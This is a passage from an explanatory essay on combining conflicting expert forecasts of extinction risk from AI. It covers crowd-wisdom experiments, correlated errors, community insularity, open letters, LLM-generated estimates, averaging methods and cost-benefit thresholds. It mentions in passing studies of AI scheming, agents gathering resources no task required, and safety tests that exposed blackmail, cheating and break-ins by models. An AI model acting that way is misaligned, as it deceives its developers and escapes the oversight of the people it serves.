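People who see one another's answers can become more confident without the group becoming more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and nothing for the rest.

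When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became much more similar, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, which made the group a worse guide for an outsider. The students nevertheless became more confident.

A piece of arithmetic explains how this is possible. If errors are squared distances from the truth, then

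error of the group's average = average error of its members − spread of their answers.

Suppose the true value is 10 and two people guess 4 and 12. Their average guess is 8, which has a squared error of 4. Their individual squared errors are 36 and 4, which average 20, and the variance of their guesses is 16. If both then switch to 8, each has a squared error of 4 and the variance falls to zero. The members are now more accurate on average, but the group's average guess is no more accurate than before. An outsider who sees two people give the same answer may take their agreement as confirmation.

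Influence can also improve the group's average. Lerner (2017), in *Penn Study*, describes an experiment in which Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola asked more than 1,300 people to estimate things like the calories in a plate of food. Some participants were placed in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of contacts, and others in networks of 40 where one person was linked to everybody. They saw their contacts' guesses and revised their own twice. The groups with equal influence became consistently more accurate, while people who saw no other guesses did not improve. Where one person had most of the influence, that person was more likely to make the group's estimates worse than better.

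Estimates improved when everyone had equal influence because people with accurate guesses tended to revise them less, which pulled the others towards the truth. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* uses a similar tendency by picking out people who resist influence. People who hold firm on a calorie estimate often know something about calories, but nobody ever finds out who was right about extinction, so someone who holds firm on that may simply be stubborn.

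But whether equal influence works best depends on the first guesses. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz's and Becker's teams. Equal influence worked better when the first guesses were fairly symmetrical, and concentrated influence worked better when a few were far too high. A few such guesses can badly distort a simple average, but a prominent member picked at random probably didn't make one of them. A few estimates of AI risk are also very high, but nobody knows whether those are the inaccurate ones.

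Members of real communities seldom have equal influence. According to *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), even an informal discussion works like a centralised network, because talkative and persuasive people have more sway over the group.

### How many independent opinions are there?

A simple formula gives the cost of shared errors. Suppose n people are equally reliable and the errors of any two of them have correlation r. The variance (squared standard deviation) of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance for one person. A smaller group of fully independent people would be just as accurate if its size were

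effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0.3, the 59 safety leaders who answered the February survey count as about three independent people. The 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody has measured r for forecasts of extinction. Measuring errors requires knowing the right answer. The table shows how much this count depends on r for the nine insiders who spoke out in September, the 59 safety leaders, and the 1,171 AI company employees who signed a statement in July 2026.

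| Assumed r | 9 people | 59 people | 1,171 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 59 | 1,171 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 37 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so beyond a few dozen people extra names add almost nothing unless r is very small.

A high r doesn't require people to give similar answers. The safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If r is 0.3, the typical size of the error they all share is

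24 × √(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 16 percentage points,

in one direction or the other. Their disagreements could therefore be entirely genuine while the whole group was much too worried, or not worried enough.

Under the same assumption, the XPT's 88 superforecasters would also be equivalent to about three independent forecasters. Their shared underestimates of AI progress suggest that their errors are correlated. Forecasters can make correlated errors without copying each other, because people with the same training who read the same evidence will often make the same mistake.

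### Shared reading, funders and friends

Someone can meet the same idea in several places without noticing that it has a single source. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group and reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She follows online forums about the future of AI, chooses a career to reduce the danger from AI, and ends up building language models at a company, where she still reads safety research on the same forums.

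Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and AI safety researchers have merged into one community. Its forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain it by both recruiting people and producing knowledge. A student who hears about the danger from AI through a reading group, a careers adviser, a forecast and a prize announcement may think that four independent sources agree, when all four come from the same community.

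Members of the community also share funders and friends. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for advanced AI. A small group of donors funds many of the programmes that train new researchers. Researchers in the San Francisco area often have close friends and partners in their own office or at an AI company. A researcher has to earn the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, a prestigious place to publish.

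These ties can affect beliefs even if nobody stands to gain financially. A researcher who doubts the danger may have to tell her friends that they are wasting their careers. Transformer also quotes researchers who worry about studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its makers. They point out that a tight-knit group writes most of these studies, and that people who already fear AI may read too much into its odd behaviour.

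Shared reading may also have influenced the February survey. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people who broadly agreed, pointed them to essays by prominent members and then polled them. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the essays.

The community is less uniform than this suggests. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has publicly called the enthusiasm for one popular line of safety research "misguided" and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and certain grantmakers. The community's funding has also become more varied. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, so a researcher who falls out with one donor now has more places to seek support.

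### Independent impressions

Some effective altruists have tried to limit the effects of deference by separating what they would believe on the evidence and arguments alone from what they believe after taking other people's opinions into account. In a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Aird called the first an "independent impression" and recommended keeping track of it. The second is usually the better guide to action, but people who state it without saying how they reached it lead others to count the same opinions twice.

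Suppose Maya, a respected researcher, has an independent impression of 20%, while Noor and Owen each have one of 2%. Noor averages her figure with Maya's and announces 11%. Owen averages his 2% with Maya's 20% and Noor's 11%, and also announces 11%. A newcomer who averages the three announcements gets 14%. If all three had announced their independent impressions, she would have got 8%. Everyone has behaved reasonably, but Maya's impression has two thirds of the weight in the newcomer's average instead of one third.

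A respected sceptic has the opposite effect. If Maya's impression were 2% and the other two people's were 20% each, the newcomer would arrive at 8% instead of 14%.

Deference can be reasonable, as when someone trusts a doctor about a vaccine. It becomes a problem when people mistake a deferred opinion for independent confirmation, or defer to the wrong person. Garfinkel thought many in this community were wrong to defer to Yudkowsky.

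### People also join because an argument persuaded them

Much of this is true of any successful field. Lung specialists share journals, funders, conferences and friends, but they agree that smoking causes cancer because the evidence is overwhelming. People who find the case for AI risk convincing have a reason to seek one another out, so we would expect them to form a close community even if the case is sound.

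The worry that machines could come to dominate humanity is decades older than the forums and donors devoted to AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that, as machines became more capable, "the catastrophe" of their dominance came nearer.

The way a belief spread doesn't show that it is false. But if people join a field because they hold a belief, their agreement gives an outsider very little evidence that the belief is true. Suppose 1,000 capable people hear the case that AI could kill everyone. A strong case might convince 600 of them, and a weak one 10. If only the people it convinces go into AI safety, a survey of the field will find unanimous agreement either way.

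An outsider would learn more from the share of listeners who found the case convincing, but nobody has counted the people who heard it, weren't convinced and went to work on something else. The Harvard audience can't be used to estimate this share, because everyone there chose to attend.

### Sceptics influence one another too

Researchers worried about AI risk have often faced pressure to keep quiet. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that, until recently, most academics dismissed work on AI alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

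Silence of this kind reinforces itself. If 30% of the researchers in a department are worried about AI but only a third of those say so, only 10% of the department appears worried. The silent ones conclude that nearly all their colleagues disagree with them, which gives them another reason to say nothing. In an AI safety office, the people who keep quiet may instead be the ones who doubt the danger.

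AI companies can also discourage worried employees from publishing. A former OpenAI researcher told the publication Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced "a much, much lower bar" than discussion of its downsides. So a lack of warnings in a company's papers is poor evidence that its researchers aren't worried.

Critics of the AI industry also have venues where they publish together. Ahmed and colleagues' study, for example, appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday about AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's introduction, which argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. Scholars who write for such an issue probably have colleagues and editors who distrust warnings about extinction, just as safety researchers have colleagues who welcome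 them.

Superforecasters may share a habit of expecting little change, which is often right on short-term questions. Those who succeeded this way will tend to find the habit sensible in one another, even though it led them to underestimate AI progress.

The social risk of holding each view also changes over time. Saphra says safety research is now a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years. A professor who voiced concern in 2015 risked more than one who does so today, so the earlier statement is better evidence of conviction. For the same reason, doubting the danger now takes more independence at a safety organisation than in a department full of sceptics.

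### What do open letters prove?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

The statement gave no probability, so people who disagreed widely about the risk could all sign it. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% could consistently sign it, because a 0.38% chance of 8 billion deaths amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. The signatures therefore show that many prominent people took the risk seriously, but not how likely they thought it was.

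In the July 2026 joint statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI progress would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The statement gives no probability and doesn't mention extinction.

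The signatories' personal comments show how much their views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with electricity, and consider it a normal technology.

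Later signatures on such a letter are weaker evidence than early ones. An employee who knows that her chief executive or chief scientist has signed risks little by adding her name, and might feel awkward refusing. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns what people know about one another's views rather than new evidence about AI.

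A list of names also doesn't show how many people declined to sign. If 20,000 employees could have signed, the 1,171 who did are 6% of them, and if 4,000 could have, they are 29%. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording or never seen the text.

In the department where two thirds of the worried researchers say nothing, a letter with many signatures would still show them that others are worried too. The senior scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines all signed *Pacing the Frontier*. These companies compete and keep much of their data from one another, so their scientists' views are probably more independent than those of four colleagues at one company. Their agreement is good evidence that AI research may soon speed up dangerously, though we can infer little from it about how likely people are to lose control as a result.

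### When 241 models give the same answer

Someone who distrusts every human community might ask an AI model instead. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general extinction question, without web access. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question.

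The 241 models' estimates are far from independent of one another. The models' training data overlaps heavily and probably includes published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk therefore thinks the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgement, and warns that AI may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. If the correlation between the models' estimates (r) were 0.9, which is again only an assumption, the 241 estimates would be equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

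Simple averaging of what people have written doesn't fully explain the models' estimates, though. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest. When models reasoned for longer, their best guesses hardly changed, but the upper ends of their ranges rose. Newer models' estimates were also closer together than those of older models. The better models may have more information about what AI can do, or they may have absorbed more of the same published estimates. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding those estimates from training.

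The models' answers can also influence human opinion. A person who hears "about 10%" from a chatbot may give that answer in a survey, and the survey's results may then become training data for later chatbots.

### Signs that agreement is independent

Readers can look for shared mistakes in forecasts, as teachers do to catch copying. Pupils may arrive at the same right answer independently, but the same strange error probably means they didn't work separately. Many of the LEAP forecasters who were optimistic about the Millennium Prize problems had relied on the same remark from Google DeepMind, so their agreement added little evidence beyond that remark.

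An estimate that someone wrote down before hearing anyone else's, as in the first stage of the XPT, can't have come from the discussion that followed. When only later estimates are available, it helps to ask people for their independent impressions and their reasons. People who can name the weakest step in their own argument are more likely to have examined it than people who offer only a number and a famous name.

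Agreement is also stronger evidence when it comes from people who had reason to resist it. A researcher who warns about AI despite colleagues' ridicule is going against social pressure, and so is a MIRI employee who says the danger is small. Neither statement is proof, because a few people in any large group enjoy being contrary.

A healthy community also lets members contradict its leading figures. Garfinkel and Hendrycks have done this in AI safety, and McCluskey openly argued to his fellow superforecasters that they were taking AI too lightly. But although the 59 safety leaders surveyed disagree about how large the risk is, none put it below 5%. We can't tell from the survey whether people who thought the risk was very small were persuaded otherwise, kept quiet, left the field or never joined.

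## How can conflicting forecasts be combined into one judgement?

After working out which opinions are independent, a reader still has to combine conflicting forecasts into one judgement she can act on. Three of the published medians are 0.38% from superforecasters, 5% from AI researchers and 25% from AI safety leaders. The groups were asked different questions, so combining their medians shows how the methods work but doesn't produce a real estimate of anything.

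### Three kinds of average

The median is the middle figure, 5%. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by three, about 10.1%. The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The odds against the three outcomes are 262 to 1, 19 to 1 and 3 to 1. Multiplying them and taking the cube root, because there are three forecasts, gives

∛(262 × 19 × 3) ≈ 24.6.

Odds of 24.6 to 1 against are a probability of 1/25.6, or about 3.9%.

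The methods differ most when one forecast is extreme.

| Forecasts | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, 5%, 25% | 5% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.0038%, 5%, 25% | 5% | 10.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.38%, 5%, 95% | 5% | 33.5% | 13.5% |

Making the lowest forecast a hundred times smaller hardly changes the arithmetic mean but cuts the geometric mean by more than three quarters. If the lowest forecast were exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the other forecasts were. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which tests ways of combining AI models' forecasts, follows a convention that returns zero in that case. Anyone who wants to include Yann LeCun's "effectively zero" in a geometric mean therefore has to decide whether he meant one in a thousand or one in a billion, because the result depends heavily on that choice.

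Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) explain in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right average depends on why the forecasters disagree. The arithmetic mean is correct if one group of forecasters has the right picture of the world and the reader can't tell which. The geometric mean is correct in some cases where forecasters have the same evidence, or equally large samples of it. Both descriptions partly fit AI, because worried and sceptical forecasters read the same incident reports but have different pictures of how AI will develop.

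### What forecasting research has found

The geometric mean has done well on questions with known answers. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Its formula, which averages log odds and then makes the result more extreme, beat several widely used methods.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that averaging forecasts helps almost entirely by cancelling random errors. The arithmetic mean also pulls forecasts towards 50%, which made untrained forecasters' averages less accurate than they could have been. A method closely related to the geometric mean of odds largely avoided this. Among superforecasters, the choice of method made no statistically significant difference.

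The median is a reasonable compromise when a few forecasts are far from the rest. It generally beat the mean in the tournament data that *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analysed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found almost no difference between the two for forecasts made by AI. Combining ten forecasts gave an error score of 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median, compared with 0.1182 for a single forecast.

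None of this shows which averaging method is best for forecasts of human extinction. The questions in the 2022 comparison were open for at most 180 days, and a method that cancels random errors can't correct a mistake that all the forecasters share. For distant events, Satopää and colleagues recommend giving forecasters relevant base rates before averaging their forecasts, but there is no agreed base rate for extinction caused by AI.

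### Pushing an average towards the extremes

An average can be too cautious even if every forecaster is well calibrated. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An expert who sees one flip land heads should forecast a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip. If two experts saw the same flip, their average of two thirds is right, but if they saw different flips and both landed heads, the right answer is three quarters and the average is still two thirds.

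Researchers therefore sometimes "extremize" an average by moving it away from 50%. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Baron, Mellers and colleagues do this by raising the odds to a power *a*, with 2.5 as an illustration. They argue that people keep their forecasts too close to 50% because they know they lack information that others may have. They have also found cases where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

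Extremizing can give very different answers about AI risk, depending on the starting point it assumes. With *a* = 2.5, the example's 3.9% falls to 0.03% if everyone started from 50% and evidence then lowered their estimates. If they started from 1% and evidence raised their estimates to 3.9%, the same adjustment should raise the figure to about 25%. The safest course is not to extremize, because nobody knows the common starting point, and worried and sceptical forecasters probably don't have one. They also share most of their evidence, which is when an ordinary average needs the least correction.

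### Whose forecast should count for more?

Equal weights are only a default. A reader might reasonably give more weight to forecasters with good records, relevant knowledge or independent views.

Forecasters' track records can help when there are enough of them. In the 2022 comparison, giving more weight to people who had been more accurate and who updated their forecasts more often reduced bias and made better use of what different people knew. Using only recent forecasts did the same. On AI, though, past accuracy gives little reason to favour either the XPT's superforecasters or its experts, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and neither has a record on extinction. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate is four years old, which is a reason to give it less weight.

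Knowledge of AI is a reason to give the researchers and safety leaders more weight, though mainly on the technical parts of the question.

Headcount is a poor way to weight the groups because it treats every forecast as independent evidence. The three medians come from 88 superforecasters, 1,321 researchers and 59 safety leaders, so headcount would give the researchers 90% of the weight, mainly because AI Impacts emailed so many people. A larger group of like-minded people deserves little more weight than a smaller one, since people who share the same errors add little to one another's evidence.

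Two readers could defend weighting the forecasts quite differently. One might trust people with proven forecasting skill and worry that safety leaders chose their field because they already feared AI. The other might think the 2022 forecasts are out of date and give most weight to people who study how AI fails.

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on superforecasters | 50% | 20% |
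| Weight on AI researchers | 30% | 30% |
| Weight on safety leaders | 20% | 50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | 7.3% |

Both readers used the same three forecasts, yet the largest of the four results is seven times the smallest. The choice of average affects the result about as much as the difference between the readers' weights. Anyone who reports only one of these figures should therefore say how they calculated it.

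### A procedure for one reader

Suppose a reader called Ines wants an estimate of her own. She can get one in five steps.

1. **Fix the outcome and the deadline.** She chooses permanent disempowerment caused by AI before 2100, with or without mass death.
2. **Form an independent impression.** Before looking at anyone's total, she works through a chain of steps like Carlsmith's, puts her own probability on each, and arrives at 2%.
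3. **Add outside opinion.** She first converts the published figures to her own question. She guesses that one case of disempowerment in eight would end in extinction, so the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 3%. She keeps the researchers' 5%, since their median was the same with a 100-year deadline, and cuts the safety leaders' 25% to 20% to remove causes other than AI. Counting herself as one voice among four, she gets a geometric mean of about 5%.
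4. **State a range.** Other plausible conversions, weights and averages give her anything from 3% to 8%. All the groups might share a mistake, so she widens this to between 1% and 20%.
5. **Name what would change it.** Agents gathering resources that no task required would raise her estimate, and a steady fall in misbehaviour, even in tests that models can't recognise, would lower it.

Several of Ines's inputs are guesses. But because she has written them down, a friend can dispute a specific one, such as the one-in-eight figure, and Ines can see how much changing it would affect her overall judgement.

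### How precise does the answer have to be?

A range from 1% to 20% is precise enough if the threshold for acting lies outside it. A safety measure is worth its cost if

probability × share of the risk removed × loss > cost.

The threshold is therefore the cost divided by the product of the loss and the share of the risk removed. Suppose that disempowerment would be as bad as losing 100 years of world economic output, and that each of two measures would remove a tenth of the risk. These figures and the costs below are illustrative.

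| Measure | Cost in years of world output | Threshold | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict safety tests | 0.01 | 0.1% | Worth it | Worth it |
| A long pause in AI development | 1 | 10% | Not worth it | Worth it |

Ines needs a better estimate to decide on the pause, but not to support the tests, which are worth running anywhere in her range. If the pause meant losing three years of output, its threshold would be 30%, and she could reject it without further research.

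The same is true of the choice between averages. The example's 3.9%, 5% and 10.1% all justify the tests, but only the arithmetic mean, 10.1%, justifies the pause, and it passes the threshold by just a tenth of a percentage point. A sensible government would not base such a costly decision on so small a margin. It could look for a cheaper or reversible version of the pause, or pay for research that might narrow the range.

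People can also agree on the probability but disagree about the threshold for a pause. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases will set a higher threshold, because patients would die waiting for those cures during a pause. Someone who thinks a pause would remove half the risk instead of a tenth will set the threshold at 2%.

### Is the risk higher than people would accept?

Two studies published in 2026 compared estimates of AI risk with what people consider tolerable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. The study ran for three rounds, from September to November 2025, and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous panellist to sway the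 rest.

The experts forecast the harm from 24 kinds of risk over a five-year period. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to things like democracy. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

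| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks, and none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", citing American dam safety guidelines. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), one of the researchers makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation.

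The comparison is fair as a point about standards, since few people would accept a dam that engineers thought had a 10% chance of killing a million people within five years. But $100 billion is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so some of these "catastrophes" would be far smaller than such a dam failure. They would also be far smaller than disempowerment, so the 12% is not a p(doom). Engineers can test their estimates for dams against many past failures, but these experts had no such record to use. The figures are arithmetic means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, and the experts rated only risks in their own fields, where they may be especially worried.

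Adding the percentages together would also overstate the total risk. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but these risks overlap. For example, a pandemic that terrorists started with help from AI could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

The second study, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security professionals, including former officials and military officers, between April and July 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, and what level of risk they considered acceptable. Forty percent gave a catastrophe at least a 5% chance by 2050, so the median was below 5%. Yet 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk at or above their own acceptable level.

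If roughly the same people answered all these questions, at least a fifth of them put the risk below 5% and still did not consider it comfortably low. People can therefore agree that a risk is too high without agreeing that it is large. However, the 61% includes people whose estimate exactly matched the most risk they would accept. The question was also specifically about the risk they would accept for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Someone who cares little about that goal might accept almost no risk for it, but more for a cure for cancer.

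The two studies are not fully independent. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is also one of the Delphi study's many co-authors, most of whom served on its panel. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey.

### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that comparing expected losses can make a tiny probability of a vast loss seem to justify anything. Philosophers illustrate this with a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic tomorrow to save a billion lives. If you doubt him, he promises to save a billion billion instead. However little you trust him, he can always name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

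Arguments about AI can work the same way. In the example, a long pause is justified only if the risk is above 10%. Someone who counts all future generations might say that disempowerment would be as bad as losing a million years of output instead of 100. The threshold then falls from 10% to one in 100,000, and nobody can estimate the risk accurately enough to rule out that it is above that level.

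One reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that the probabilities in dispute aren't tiny. Homeowners sensibly insure against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 263. If the loss is set at 100 years of output, a probability of that size justifies the tests but not the pause, so a small probability doesn't justify every precaution when the stakes have a limit. But this reply works only if the estimates are roughly right, and members of the public who said 2% when asked in one format said one in 30 million when asked in another.

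Precautions can also have a tiny chance of causing enormous harm. A world authority strong enough to stop all AI research might become a permanent dictatorship, and a pause might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Anyone who counts one-in-a-million disasters from AI also has to count those from precautions, and may then be unable to tell whether precautions would increase or reduce the expected harm. The decision has to depend on the risks for which there is some evidence.

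Ignoring every risk below a cut-off doesn't work. If the cut-off were one in 10,000, a government could ignore 10,000 independent dangers just below it, though together they would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. A better rule is to ask for evidence that a measure would reduce the risk, and for stronger evidence the more burdensome the measure is. The mugger fails this test because nothing suggests that giving him a wallet would save anyone. There is some evidence for testing AI models before release, since tests have already exposed blackmail, cheating and break-ins that developers then tried to prevent. A burdensome pause in AI development needs a stronger case, including reasons to think that people would use the extra time to make AI safer and that other countries would not carry on regardless.
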